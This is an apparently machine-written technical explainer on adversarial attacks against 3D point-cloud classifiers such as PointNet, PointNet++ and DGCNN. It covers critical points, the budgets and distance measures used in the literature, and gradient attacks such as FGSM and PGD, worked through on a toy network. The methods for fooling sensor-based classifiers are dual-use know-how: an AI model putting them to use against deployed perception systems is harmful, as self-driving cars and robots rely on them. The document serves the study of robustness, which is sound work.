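# Adversarial attacks on point-cloud classifiers: moving and dropping points against PointNet, PointNet++ and DGCNN

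## What are these classifiers, and what is an adversarial attack on one?

An adversarial attack on a point-cloud classifier is a deliberate, usually small change to a set of 3D points that makes a neural network misclassify the object they represent. A point cloud is an unordered set of points, each with three coordinates (x, y, z). Laser scanners (LiDAR) and depth cameras produce point clouds. Self-driving cars and robots carry these sensors, so researchers treat the attacks as a safety matter. The classifier takes the points, usually 1,024, and returns a score for each kind of object in its training data, such as chair, airplane or bathtub. Its answer is the kind of object with the highest score.

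The research often uses three networks: PointNet (2016), PointNet++ (2017) and DGCNN (Dynamic Graph CNN, 2018). They are old by machine-learning standards but remain in use as test subjects. *Beyond Defenses* (Alonso, Li and Li, 2026) uses all three as examples of designs vulnerable to small, well-chosen changes in their input.

### Point clouds and the ModelNet40 benchmark

A point cloud is a list of coordinates whose order has no meaning, so a classifier has to give the same answer however the list is shuffled. Ordinary image networks rely on each pixel having a fixed place and fixed neighbours in a grid. Before 2016 most researchers avoided the problem by converting the points into a regular format, either a 3D grid of small cubes (voxels) or a set of pictures rendered from several sides. Voxels use a lot of memory and blur fine detail.

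The standard test is ModelNet40, a set of 12,311 computer-aided design (CAD) models in 40 categories. The official split is 9,843 models for training and 2,468 for testing, so each test model accounts for about 0.04 percentage points of accuracy. ModelNet40 is the well-annotated part of ModelNet, a larger collection that first appeared in *3D ShapeNets* (2014) with 151,128 models in 660 categories. The researchers downloaded models from 3D Warehouse and from 261 CAD websites indexed by the search engine Yobi3D, and added an older set from Princeton. They paid Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to check the category labels, then went through every model by hand to remove stray items, such as a piece of floor or a person standing beside the object. *Volumetric and Multi-View CNNs for Object Classification on 3D Data* (2016) gives ModelNet's total as 127,915 models in 662 categories.

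CAD models are surfaces, so they have to be converted into points. *PointNet* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2016) sampled 1,024 points from each model's surface, in proportion to the area of each face, and scaled the result to fit a sphere of radius 1. Later work mostly followed this procedure. The resulting clouds are complete, clean and evenly spaced. A real scanner misses the far side of an object and collects more points from the nearest parts, so attack results on ModelNet40 are based on cleaner data than real sensors produce.

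### PointNet: one network per point, then a maximum

Qi and colleagues built PointNet on a single formula. For a cloud X made of points xᵢ,

f(X) = γ( MAX h(xᵢ) )

The function h is a small neural network that processes each point separately, with the same weights for every point. It passes the three coordinates through layers of 64, 64, 64, 128 and 1,024 units, giving each point 1,024 numbers, called features. For each feature, MAX then keeps only the largest value across all the points in the cloud. This step, called max pooling, reduces a table of 1,024 points by 1,024 features to a single row of 1,024 maxima. Finally, γ, an ordinary classifier with layers of 512 and 256 units, turns that row into 40 class scores, which softmax converts into probabilities.

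The maximum of a set does not depend on the order of its members, so shuffling the points does not change the result. Other operations are also unaffected by order, and Qi and colleagues tested several on ModelNet40. Max pooling reached 87.1% accuracy, averaging the features 83.8%, and a weighted sum with learned weights 83.0%. A recurrent network that processed the points as a sequence reached 78.5%. Sorting the points and feeding them to a plain network gave 45.0%.

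Qi and colleagues plotted which positions in space produced a high value for a given feature, and found that each feature responded to its own region. The maximum of a feature over the cloud therefore shows, roughly, whether the object has any surface in that region.

The full version of PointNet adds two alignment networks. One predicts a 3 × 3 matrix that transforms the whole cloud into a standard pose, and the other similarly transforms the features partway through h. With both, accuracy rises from 87.1% to 89.2%. Each is a small PointNet with its own max pooling, a detail that most explanations of PointNet's robustness leave out.

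### A toy network

A network small enough to work by hand shows how max pooling behaves. Take four points in the plane: A (2, 0), B (−1, 0), C (0, 3) and D (0.5, 0.5). For a point with coordinates (x₁, x₂), let

h(x₁, x₂) = (x₁, −x₁, x₂)

so that each point has three features. The maxima of these record how far the shape reaches to the right, to the left and upwards.

| Point | Feature 1: x₁ | Feature 2: −x₁ | Feature 3: x₂ |
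|---|---|---|---|
| A (2, 0) | **2** | −2 | 0 |
| B (−1, 0) | −1 | **1** | 0 |
| C (0, 3) | 0 | 0 | **3** |
| D (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Maximum | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The last step, γ, produces a decision. In any classifier, the margin is the true class's score before softmax minus the highest score among the other classes. The classifier is right when the margin is positive and wrong when it is negative. The toy network has two classes, and its margin is the sum of the three maxima minus 5. For this cloud, the margin is 2 + 1 + 3 − 5 = 1, so the network classifies it correctly.

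### Critical points, and the claim that they make PointNet robust

A critical point is one that supplies the largest value of at least one feature at the max-pooling layer. In the toy network, A supplies the largest value of feature 1, B of feature 2 and C of feature 3, so all three are critical. D supplies none, so deleting D leaves the three maxima, and therefore the margin, unchanged.

Qi and colleagues proved this for PointNet in general. Any cloud S has a critical set of at most K points, where K is the number of features at the max-pooling layer. The set is formed by picking, for each feature, one point that attains the maximum. S also has a much larger upper-bound set, made of every position in space where no feature exceeds its maximum over S. Any cloud that includes the whole critical set and stays inside the upper-bound set gives exactly the same output as S, because the critical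 points keep the maxima from falling and no other point exceeds them. In the toy network, the upper-bound set is the region where x₁ lies between −1 and 2 and x₂ is at most 3. Adding a thousand points there would not change the margin.

Qi and colleagues argued from this that PointNet is robust to missing and extra points, and they tested the argument on the version without alignment networks. They trained on full clouds of 1,024 points and deleted points only at test time. With half the points gone, accuracy fell by 2.4 percentage points when the remaining points were evenly spread and by 3.8 when the deletion was random. In a comparison with VoxNet, a network that works on a 32 × 32 × 32 grid of voxels, losing half the points reduced VoxNet's accuracy from 86.3% to 46.0% and PointNet's by 3.7 percentage points. PointNet's accuracy also stayed above 80% when a fifth of the cloud consisted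 of outliers, provided that its training data had included outliers too.

Later work supports the random-loss result. In *PointCloud Saliency Maps*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2018) deleted 200 of the 1,024 points at random, and PointNet still had 87.7% accuracy on ModelNet40.

The theorem explains less of this than it seems to. PointNet has 1,024 features and its input has 1,024 points, so the limit of K critical points still allows every point to be critical. In practice, one point often supplies many features and the critical points form a sparse skeleton of the object, but the theorem does not guarantee this. Shrinking the pooling layer to 64 features would limit the critical set to 64 points, but it lowers accuracy by 2 to 4 percentage points. Randomly dropping half the cloud should also remove about half of the critical points, and the theorem's guarantee no longer applies once critical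 points are lost. Accuracy probably survives because h is continuous, so a lost critical point usually has a close neighbour whose features are nearly as large and can replace it.

That protection depends on points being lost at random. Random deletion rarely removes a critical point and all its neighbours together, but an attacker who targets critical points can remove them all.

### PointNet++ and DGCNN: adding neighbourhoods

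PointNet's function h computes each point's features without using any other point, so it cannot detect that two points lie on the same edge or that a patch of surface is curved. PointNet++ and DGCNN address this limitation in different ways.

Qi, Yi and colleagues (2017), in *PointNet++*, applied PointNet to small pieces of the cloud and then to the results. Each round has three steps:

1. **Sampling.** Farthest-point sampling picks a set of centres. It starts with one point and repeatedly adds whichever remaining point is farthest from all those it has already chosen, so the centres cover the object evenly.
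2. **Grouping.** Around each centre, the network gathers the points within a fixed radius, up to a set limit.
3. **A small PointNet.** The network subtracts the centre's coordinates from each point in the group, which leaves only the local shape. A small shared network then processes the points, and a maximum over the group gives one feature vector for that centre.

In the basic version, the first round uses 512 centres and a radius of 0.2, in a cloud of radius 1. The second round groups those 512 centres around 128 new ones, with a radius of 0.4. A final small PointNet pools the remaining points into 1,024 features, and a classifier much like PointNet's produces the scores. The multi-scale version uses three radii in each of the first two rounds and joins the results. PointNet++ reaches 90.7% on ModelNet40 from 1,024 points, and 91.9% from 5,000 points with the direction the surface faces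 at each one.

Small groups are a weakness when a cloud is sparse, because they end up nearly empty. In the PointNet++ paper, Qi and colleagues addressed this by randomly dropping points from each training cloud, at a rate chosen at random for that cloud, up to 95%. A multi-scale network trained this way lost less than one percentage point of accuracy when they cut the test clouds from 1,024 points to 256. A single-scale network trained without dropping points failed on sparse clouds. Robustness to random point loss therefore depends partly on training, and max pooling alone does not guarantee it.

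DGCNN works with pairs of points. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamic Graph CNN for Learning on Point Clouds*, introduced an operation that they call EdgeConv. For each point xᵢ it finds the 20 nearest neighbours xⱼ. For every such pair it computes an edge feature from two inputs, the point itself and the offset to its neighbour:

edge feature = h(xᵢ, xⱼ − xᵢ)

The term xᵢ gives the patch's position within the object, and xⱼ − xᵢ gives the patch's shape. The network then takes the maximum of each feature across the 20 neighbours to get the new features of xᵢ.

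The network is called "dynamic" because it searches for each point's neighbours again at each of its four layers. The first layer replaces each point's three coordinates with 64 features, and later searches find the points whose features are closest. Points on two legs of a table, far apart in space but alike in shape, can therefore become neighbours. The network then joins the features from all four layers, expands them to 1,024 per point, pools over the whole cloud and classifies it.

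Wang and colleagues measured how much each part contributes to accuracy. Accuracy was 91.7% when the graph stayed fixed after the first search and the network used the raw coordinates of both points instead of the offset. Using the offset raised accuracy to 92.2%, and also rebuilding the graph raised it to 92.9%. When points were dropped at random, DGCNN stayed reasonably accurate down to half the points, but its accuracy fell sharply below 512 points.

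| | PointNet | PointNet++ | DGCNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input to the first shared layers | One point | One point relative to its group's centre | One point and its offset to a neighbour |
| Neighbourhood | None | All points within a fixed radius | 20 nearest neighbours |
| Where the network measures nearness | – | 3D space | 3D space first, then feature space |
| Pooling | Whole cloud | Each group, then whole cloud | Each neighbourhood, then whole cloud |
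| Accuracy on ModelNet40, 1,024 points | 89.2% | 90.7% | 92.9% |

Wang and colleagues also observed that PointNet is a special case of DGCNN in which each point's only neighbour is itself. Zheng and colleagues noted that the theory of critical points fits networks in which a single point determines each pooled feature. It fits PointNet++ and DGCNN less well than PointNet, because each of their pooled features draws on a whole neighbourhood of points. This difference is one reason why the three networks fail in different ways.

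### Adversarial examples and the gradient that finds them

The idea of an adversarial example comes from image recognition. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) for inputs that differ almost imperceptibly from ones a network classifies correctly, yet receive the wrong label. In their tests on handwritten digits, random Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, on pixels that run from 0 to 1, made the digits hard for a person to read, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly. Adversarial changes about one sixteenth of that size reduced accuracy to zero. The definition has barely changed since. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) also describes an altered input that is very close to a natural one but produces a different, incorrect output.

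The random-loss experiments therefore show very little about how point-cloud classifiers withstand adversarial attacks. *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds* (Xiang, Qi and Li, 2018) notes that PointNet's robustness tests covered missing points and random disturbance but not adversarial manipulation. Its co-author Charles Qi was also the first author of both PointNet and PointNet++. *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Point Sets* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2019) reports that PointNet is vulnerable to carefully chosen corruption.

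Most attackers use a gradient to choose their changes. In training, a computer works out how the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answer is, would change with each of the network's weights, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses the same procedure, backpropagation, to compute in one pass how the loss would change with each coordinate of the *input*. For a cloud of 1,024 points, the result is 3,072 numbers, three per point, which can be drawn as an arrow at each point. The arrow shows the direction in which moving the point raises the loss fastest, and its length is the rate of increase.

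In the toy network these arrows can be read straight off the table. It is simplest to use the margin, which falls as the loss rises. (With two classes the standard loss is ln(1 + e^−margin), or about 0.31 at a margin of 1.)

| Point | Gradient of the margin | To lower the margin |
|---|---|---|
| A (2, 0) | (1, 0) | Move left |
| B (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | Move right |
| C (0, 3) | (0, 1) | Move down |
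| D (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) | No small move has any effect |

D has a zero gradient because no maximum depends on it. Zhang and colleagues likewise state that in PointNet, only critical points have a nonzero gradient just before the pooling layer. D's gradient is zero only locally, though. If D moved right, the maxima would not change until it passed x₁ = 2, where it would overtake A and become critical.

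Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that small moves can be enough because their effects add up across many inputs. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average size m. If every input changes by a tiny amount ε in whichever direction helps the attack, the score changes by ε × m × n, which grows with n even though each input barely changes. Networks are not weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave enough like them over short distances. Alonso and colleagues apply the argument to point clouds, where n is three times the number of points. With 3,072 coordinates and an average weight of 0.1, a shift of 0.01 in each coordinate would move the score by about 3. Max pooling reduces the number of inputs that matter, since non-critical points contribute nothing, but it also makes the network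 depend more on the points that remain.

### Who the attacker is, and what counts as success

The network under attack is called the victim. An attacker can shift existing points, add new ones or drop some. Researchers also classify attacks by what the attacker knows and wants. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on 3D Point Cloud Classification* (Naderi and Bajić, 2023) collects the standard definitions. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the victim's architecture and all its weights, and can therefore compute gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit point clouds and observe the victim's output. Grey-box attacks cover everything in between.

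The two kinds of attack differ mostly in how many times the attacker has to run the network. A white-box attacker gets the whole gradient of the toy network in one pass. A black-box attacker who can read the scores could estimate the gradient by nudging each coordinate in turn, but every step of the attack would then take eight extra queries for the toy network's four points and 3,072 for a real cloud. If the victim returns only a label, most small nudges leave that label unchanged, so the attacker learns nothing from them. Attackers usually get around this by computing the attack on another network and hoping it also works on the victim.

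An untargeted attack succeeds if the victim gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the victim gives the wrong answer the attacker chose in advance, such as "chair" for a bottle. Targeted attacks are harder because on ModelNet40 only one answer counts as success, compared with 39 for an untargeted attack. Xiang and colleagues ran only targeted attacks and looked for the smallest change that produces the chosen class. Zhang and colleagues ran only untargeted attacks, fixed in advance how much change they would allow, and measured how many clouds the victim still classified correctly. Success rates from these two settings are not comparable. In the toy network, the two goals are the same because there are only two classes, so the only wrong answer is also the only possible target.

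## What can an attacker change, and how is the change measured?

An attack on an image changes the pixels' values within a set range, usually 0 to 255, and leaves the pixel grid as it is. A point in a point cloud has only a position, and its coordinates can take any value, so an attacker can put it far from the object. The attacker can also change the number of points. The points have no fixed order, so the tenth point in one file need not correspond to the tenth in another. Xiang and colleagues argued that, because of these differences, image attacks and the distances used to keep them small do not carry over directly to point clouds.

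### Shifting, adding and dropping

Shifting replaces a point xᵢ with xᵢ + δᵢ, where δᵢ is a small movement in any direction. The number of points stays the same, and each shifted point has a known original position. Most research concerns shifting. In *Transferable and Undefendable Point Cloud Attacks via Medial Axis Transform*, Tang, Gao and colleagues (2025) attribute this focus to the method's simplicity and effectiveness.

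Adding points leaves the original ones unchanged. A new point could go anywhere, so the search space is very large. Xiang and colleagues narrowed it by starting each new point as a copy of an existing one and then moving it. They discarded copies that barely moved, because these did not change the shape.

Dropping removes points from the cloud. Xiang and colleagues did not allow it because they wanted the cloud to keep covering the object's surface. Zhang and colleagues considered it more realistic than moving points. Real scanners already lose points when something blocks the view, whereas an attacker could hardly move every point on a physical object by a precise amount.

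The toy network from the previous section is vulnerable to shifting and dropping points, but not to adding them to this cloud. A new point can raise a maximum but never lower it, and the toy margin rises with every maximum. PointNet is more vulnerable to added points because a high feature value can count against the true class in its final classifier γ.

### Distances that need matched points

The simplest distances compare each point with its own starting position. For a cloud of N points with movements δ₁ to δ_N,

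L2 = √( ‖δ₁‖² + ‖δ₂‖² + … + ‖δ_N‖² )

where ‖δᵢ‖ is the straight-line length of a movement. L∞ (L-infinity) is the largest change in any single coordinate of any point.

Both distances require matching each new point to the old one it came from. Swapping A and B in the toy network's list gives a row-by-row L2 distance of √(9 + 9), or about 4.2, although the shape and the network's output stay the same. Adding or dropping points leaves no one-to-one matching, so neither distance is defined for those attacks.

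L2 does not show how the movement is distributed among the points. One point that moves by 1 and 100 points that each move by 0.1 both give an L2 of 1, but the single point is a visible outlier. A limit on L∞ prevents large outliers but does not restrict how many points move. The distance it allows also depends on the direction relative to the axes. With a limit of 0.18, a point can move 0.18 along the x-axis but 0.18 × √3, or about 0.31, along the diagonal.

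### Distances between unmatched sets

Chamfer and Hausdorff distances avoid matching by looking for the nearest point. The one-sided versions take each point x′ of the altered cloud X′ and measure how far it is from the nearest point x of the original cloud X:

Chamfer(X′ → X) = average over x′ of ( min over x of ‖x′ − x‖ )

Hausdorff(X′ → X) = maximum over x′ of ( min over x of ‖x′ − x‖ )

Zhang and colleagues used these distances unsquared, while Xiang and colleagues squared each one before taking the average or maximum. Two-sided versions also measure from the original cloud to the altered one. A two-sided Chamfer distance adds or averages the results from the two directions, and a two-sided Hausdorff distance takes the larger.

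Chamfer distance is an average, so a single outlier may barely change it. In a cloud of 1,024 points, one point at a distance of 1 adds only about 0.001. Hausdorff distance is a maximum, so it is the same for one stray point as for 500 equally distant ones. Zhang and colleagues chose Chamfer because stray points are common in real scans and can strongly affect Hausdorff distance.

Xiang and colleagues called their version, which uses squared distances, a "measurement" because it breaks the triangle inequality, the rule that a direct route is never longer than a detour. If a point moves by 1 and then by another 1 in the same direction, the squared distance is 1 for each step but 4 for the total move. An attacker who takes many small steps therefore cannot add up their squared distances to check that the total move is within a squared budget.

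A more serious gap is that the one-sided distances don't account for missing points. Dropping points always scores zero because every surviving point is still at its original position. An attacker can get the same effect by moving one point onto another. If C in the toy network moves onto A, L2 is 3.6, but the one-sided Chamfer and Hausdorff distances are both zero, even though the network has lost its highest point.

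Measuring Chamfer distance in both directions registers dropped points, but only weakly in a dense cloud. If 1,024 points are placed at random on a sphere of radius 1, each is on average about 0.055 from its nearest neighbour. If 200 scattered points are then dropped and each has a surviving neighbour at that distance, the average distance from the original cloud to the altered one is only about 0.011. Zhang and colleagues therefore described two-sided Chamfer distance as insensitive to dropping. The distance still increases with the number of missing points, as *LiDAR-SHIELD* (2026) found in tests on networks that detect objects in whole LiDAR scenes.

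Papers on dropping points usually measure the change by counting points. Zhang and colleagues used the difference in the number of points between the original and attacked clouds, which works for pure dropping or pure adding but is zero if an attacker deletes 50 points and adds 50 elsewhere. For added points, Xiang and colleagues counted those farther than a set threshold from the original cloud. This count changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient, and they reported it after the attack instead of minimising it.

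### Three attacks on the toy network

The toy network's margin is 1 for the original cloud. Two shifting attacks bring it to zero, where any further movement in the same direction produces an error. One moves C down by 1, and the other moves A left, B right and C down by 1/3 each. Deleting C instead takes the margin well below zero.

| | Move C by 1 | Move A, B and C by 1/3 each | Delete C |
|---|---|---|---|
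| Margin afterwards | 0 | 0 | −1.5 |
| Points changed | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| L2 | 1 | 0.577 | Undefined |
| L∞ | 1 | 0.333 | Undefined |
| One-sided Chamfer, plain | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| One-sided Chamfer, squared | 0.25 | 0.083 | 0 |
| One-sided Hausdorff, squared | 1 | 0.111 | 0 |
| Chamfer from original to altered cloud, squared | 0.25 | 0.083 | 1.625 |

The two shifting attacks have the same effect on the classifier, but which one is smaller depends on the measure. Spreading the movement over three points gives a smaller L2 distance, while moving C alone changes fewer points. Plain Chamfer distance is the same for both because the total movement is 1 in each case. Squared Chamfer distance is a third as large for the spread-out attack, because squaring gives more weight to one long movement than to several short ones with the same total. The choice of distance therefore affects which attack an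 optimiser will find, as well as how large the attack looks afterwards.

Deleting C is the most damaging of the three but scores zero on every one-sided distance. The squared Chamfer distance measured from the original cloud is 1.625, because C's nearest surviving neighbour, D, is far away. Real clouds are much denser, so one missing point would change this distance far less.

### Why budgets from different papers do not match

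A budget is the most change an attacker may make. Papers set it using different distance measures, and sometimes different versions of the same measure, so the numbers are hard to compare. Some conversions are possible. For example, if every point in a 1,024-point cloud moves the same distance, the L2 norm of the whole change is √1,024, or 32, times that distance.

*Extending Adversarial Attacks and Defenses to Deep 3D Point Cloud Classifiers* (Liu, Yu and Su, 2019) gives several of its untargeted attacks an L2 budget of 1 for the whole cloud. That is enough to move every point by 1/32 (0.031), or to move a single point by 1, the full radius of the cloud. For targeted attacks the budget is 5, or 0.156 per point if spread evenly.

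Other attacks in the same paper moved each point by 0.05, which would give an L2 of 1.6 if all 1,024 points moved. Liu and colleagues measured an average of 1.2 for the single-step version on PointNet, which is what moving about 576 points would give. The rest may have had zero gradient, as non-critical points do. Another attack moved one point at a time for ten steps, by 0.5 in each coordinate. It moved at most ten points, about 1% of the cloud, but its average L2 of 2.6 was the largest in the comparison.

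Zhang and colleagues used a one-sided, plain Chamfer budget of 0.03 in their transfer tests, which allows a much larger L2 than Liu and colleagues' budget of 1. An attack that reaches the Chamfer limit has an L2 of at least 0.03 × 32 = 0.96, but the L2 could be about 3.1 if 100 points each moved about 0.31 away from the surface. In contrast, any attack with an L2 of 1 or less has a plain Chamfer distance of at most 0.031. If the 0.03 were a squared Chamfer distance, an attack that reached it would have an L2 of at least 5.5.

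The Chamfer budget for added points also depends on whether the distances are summed or averaged. Zhang and colleagues treated the distance for the added points alone as equal to the distance for the whole altered cloud. This is true of the sum, because the original points contribute nothing. But when 16 points are added to 1,024, the average over the added points is 65 times the average over the whole cloud.

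Many recent papers use L∞ budgets of 0.18 and 0.45. Both come from *AdvPC* (2019), in which Hamdi, Rojas and colleagues limited each coordinate separately. They chose 0.18 because their attack on DGCNN reached its maximum success there, and described 0.45 as "arbitrarily chosen" from the middle of the remaining range. Neither came from a test of what people can see. A per-coordinate limit of 0.18 lets a point move by up to 0.31, several times the typical spacing between points, and 0.45 allows 0.78, more than three-quarters of the cloud's radius.

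Later papers sometimes used the same numbers with a different meaning. *Towards a 3D Transfer-based Black-box Attack via Critical Feature Guidance* (Pang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also writes the limit as L∞, but its algorithm moves each point only along the surface normal, the direction perpendicular to the surface, and limits the length of that movement. At a limit of 0.18, a point can therefore move up to 0.18 instead of 0.31.

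Tang and colleagues used L∞ budgets of 0.18 and 0.45 for an attack that represents an object as 128 spheres that fit inside it, alters the spheres and samples a new cloud of 1,024 points from them. There is no obvious matching between the old and new points, and the paper does not explain how L∞ applies to a resampled cloud. The attack's penalty on Chamfer distance is ten times as strong at 0.18 as at 0.45.

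| Budget for 1,024 points | Movement per point | L2 for the whole cloud |
|---|---|---|
| L2 of 1 (Liu and colleagues) | 0.031 if spread evenly | Up to 1 |
| 0.05 per point (Liu and colleagues) | 0.05 | Up to 1.6 |
| Plain Chamfer of 0.03, fully spent (Zhang and colleagues) | At least 0.03 on average | At least 0.96 |
| L∞ of 0.18 per coordinate (Hamdi and colleagues) | Up to 0.31 | Up to 10.0 |
| L∞ of 0.45 per coordinate (Hamdi and colleagues) | Up to 0.78 | Up to 24.9 |
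| 0.18 along the normal (Pang and colleagues) | Up to 0.18 | Up to 5.8 |

The L∞ rows give only upper limits on L2, because an attack can stay within an L∞ budget of 0.18 while moving a single point. That budget allows up to ten times the L2 that Liu and colleagues allowed in their untargeted attacks, so a higher success rate at 0.18 does not show that an attack is better.

Squaring causes a similar problem when papers report the distances of finished attacks. Tang and colleagues listed Hausdorff distances of about 0.05 to 0.09 for three attacks with a per-coordinate limit of 0.18, but did not give their formula for the distance. The farthest point is 0.05 to 0.09 from its nearest original neighbour if these are plain distances, and 0.22 to 0.30 away if they are squared. Both readings are possible under that limit.

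### What current benchmarks use

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Analyzing Robust Point Cloud Recognition*, complained that most papers used substantially different datasets, budgets and measures. They proposed common limits on ModelNet40: an L∞ budget of 0.16 for shifting, 100 points for adding and 200 for dropping. These limits make shifting attacks easier to compare with one another, but there is no common measure for comparing a shift of 0.16 with the deletion of 200 points.

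Ji and colleagues also reported one-sided, squared Chamfer and Hausdorff distances. They describe Hausdorff distance in the usual way, but the printed formula has the maximum and minimum in the wrong order. Taken literally, it gives a distance of 6.5 instead of 0 between the toy cloud and an identical copy.

Recent work has no common limit on how much an attack may change a point cloud. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *APC*, tested defences for PointNet, PointNet++ and DGCNN against eleven attacks: eight that shift points, two that add them and one that drops them. All the attacks were untargeted and white-box, and were run on clouds of 1,024 points from ModelNet40 and ScanObjectNN, a set of scans of real objects. The main text gives no distance limit shared by all the attacks, so readers can use the results to compare defences against a given attack, but not to rank the attacks by how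 much damage they do for a given amount of change.

Attack papers increasingly report several measures. *Generating Adversarial Point Clouds Using Diffusion Model* (2025) gives both Chamfer and Hausdorff distances. Its comparisons include an attack that drops 400 points, for which the one-sided versions of these distances would be zero. Pang and colleagues considered L∞ insufficient to keep an attack hard to see, so they added a Chamfer penalty. *Topo-ADV* (2026) measures surface curvature and how evenly the points are spaced, because a cloud can stay within a small distance limit and still look rough or clumped.

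## How do gradient attacks move the points?

The gradient gives a direction for each point but not a distance, and it is accurate only for small movements. Gradient attacks differ mainly in how they set the distances and how often they recompute the gradient. All the attacks below shift existing points and assume that the attacker has the victim model's weights.

### Three ways to scale a single step

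The simplest gradient attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced for images in 2014. It changes the input x in a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(g)

Here g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and the sign function replaces each component of g with +1, −1 or 0. Every pixel with a nonzero gradient therefore changes by exactly ε, up or down, which is the most that an L∞ limit of ε allows. Of all single steps within that limit, this one gives the largest increase in loss, as estimated from the gradient. For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the chosen wrong class and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

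Liu and colleagues described three versions for point clouds. In the table, gᵢ is the gradient at point i, made up of three numbers.

| Version | Movement of point i | What ε sets |
|---|---|---|
| Sign per coordinate | ε · sign(gᵢ) | The change in each coordinate |
| Normalised per point | ε · gᵢ / ‖gᵢ‖ | The distance each point moves |
| Normalised over the whole cloud | ε · gᵢ / √(‖g₁‖² + … + ‖g_N‖²) | The L2 distance for the whole cloud |

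All three discard the overall size of the gradient, which depends on how confident the classifier is. With the two-class loss used for the toy network, the loss changes by about 0.27 per unit of margin when the margin is 1, but by only 0.00005 when it is 10. Without normalisation, an attack would barely move a cloud that the classifier labels confidently.

The sign version suits pixels better than points. A pixel's value can only go up or down, so the sign keeps all the information about direction. A point can move in any direction in space, but if all three of its gradient components are nonzero, the sign function allows only eight directions, towards the corners of a cube. For example, a gradient of (1, 0.1, 0.1) is almost parallel to the x-axis, but the sign version moves the point along (1, 1, 1), about 47 degrees away. Liu and colleagues left this version out of their main tests because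 it restricts movement so much, although the iterative forms of all three versions had similar success rates in preliminary tests.

Normalising over the whole cloud preserves the directions and relative sizes of the gradients, so a point with a gradient ten times as long moves ten times as far. Suppose 100 points have nonzero gradients, 99 of length 1 and one of length 10. With a budget of 1, the 99 points move 0.07 each and the remaining point moves 0.71, most of the way from the surface of the cloud to its centre, which makes it an outlier. Normalising per point prevents such outliers by moving every point the same distance, but a point with almost no influence on the loss then moves as far as the most important one.

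The usual complaint about these methods is still that they produce outliers. *PWAVEP* (2026), a paper on removing adversarial changes from point clouds, describes direct adaptations of image attacks as highly successful but often easy to notice, because some points are detached from the object.

### One step on the toy network

In the toy network, the gradients at A, B and C each have length 1, so moving each point by 1/3 reduces the margin from 1 to 0 and raises the loss from 0.31 to 0.69. Because the gradients are equally long and lie along the axes, all three versions give the same step, with ε set to 1/3 for the first two and to 0.577 for the whole-cloud version.

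The versions give different results when one feature matters more than the others. Suppose the final classifier multiplies the third maximum by 3 and subtracts 11 instead of 5. The margin is still 2 + 1 + 9 − 11 = 1, but C's gradient is now three times as long as A's or B's.

| Step that brings the margin to zero | A moves | B moves | C moves | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised per point | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.346 |
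| Normalised over the whole cloud | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.273 | 0.302 |

The whole-cloud version needs less total L2 movement but moves C farther. In general, among steps of the same L2 length, the one proportional to the gradient raises the loss most, as long as the step is small enough for the gradient to remain accurate.

### Why max pooling hides points from the attack

Point D does not move in any of these steps because its gradient is zero. In PointNet, a point affects the output through the features for which it supplies the maximum. Its gradient is therefore a sum over those features:

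gᵢ = sum over features j supplied by point i of (change in loss per unit of maximum j) × (change in feature j per unit of movement of point i)

A point that supplies no feature's maximum receives no gradient through PointNet's max pooling. Just before pooling, PointNet has a table of 1,024 points by 1,024 features, which is more than a million entries. Apart from ties, only one entry per feature can have a nonzero gradient, or about 0.1% of the table.

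In the version of PointNet without alignment networks, only critical points, which supply a maximum at the final pooling layer, have gradients on their coordinates. With alignment networks, other points can have them too, because each alignment network has its own max pooling. A point that supplies no maximum at the final layer may still supply one in an alignment network, and moving it then changes the matrix that transforms the whole cloud.

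The definition of the sign function also affects hidden points. If sign(0) is 0, they stay where they are. Zhang and colleagues printed a definition in which sign(0) is +1, which would move every hidden point by the full step. On the toy network, this raises the attack's L2 distance from 0.577 to 0.943 without changing the margin. Their own experiments used a different formula that avoids this problem.

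A point that starts with no gradient can gain one during an attack. If C moves down by 3 in one step, the original gradient predicts that the toy margin will fall by 3. The margin falls by only 2.5, because C drops below D and D's height of 0.5 becomes the new maximum. D now has a gradient and C has none. An attack that computes the gradient only once cannot take this change into account.

### Repeating the step, and staying within a budget

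The iterative version takes a small step, recomputes the gradient at the new positions and repeats. This lets the attack change direction as new points become critical. It is called the iterative fast gradient method (IFGM) or the basic iterative method (BIM).

Many small steps can add up to a large movement, so the attacker needs a way to enforce the budget. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does this after every step:

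1. Compute the gradient at the points' current positions.
2. Move the points a short distance to raise the loss.
3. If the total movement from the original cloud exceeds the budget, replace it with the nearest movement that does not.

The third step, projection, is simple for the common budgets. With an L∞ budget, the attacker limits each coordinate's change to ε in either direction. With an L2 budget, the attacker shrinks all the movements by the same factor until their combined L2 norm is within the budget.

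An attack on the original toy network uses steps of 0.2 and an L∞ budget of 0.3. After one step, A, B and C have each moved 0.2 and the margin is 0.4. The second step would bring each point's total movement to 0.4, so the projection reduces it to 0.3, where the margin is 0.1. Further steps change nothing, and the attack fails. It would succeed with any budget above 1/3.

Papers use these names inconsistently. In some descriptions, including Alonso and colleagues', BIM also keeps its steps within an L∞ limit, so it can be almost the same computation as PGD. Ji and colleagues use "PGD" for a method from Liu and colleagues' paper that projects moved points onto the object's surface rather than back within a budget.

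Zhang and colleagues' pointwise gradient method is also iterative. At each step it lowers the probability of the true class instead of raising the loss, and normalises the gradient over the whole cloud. They found that this worked better and converged more steadily than taking signs. (They also tested a variant with momentum to help the attack transfer between networks.)

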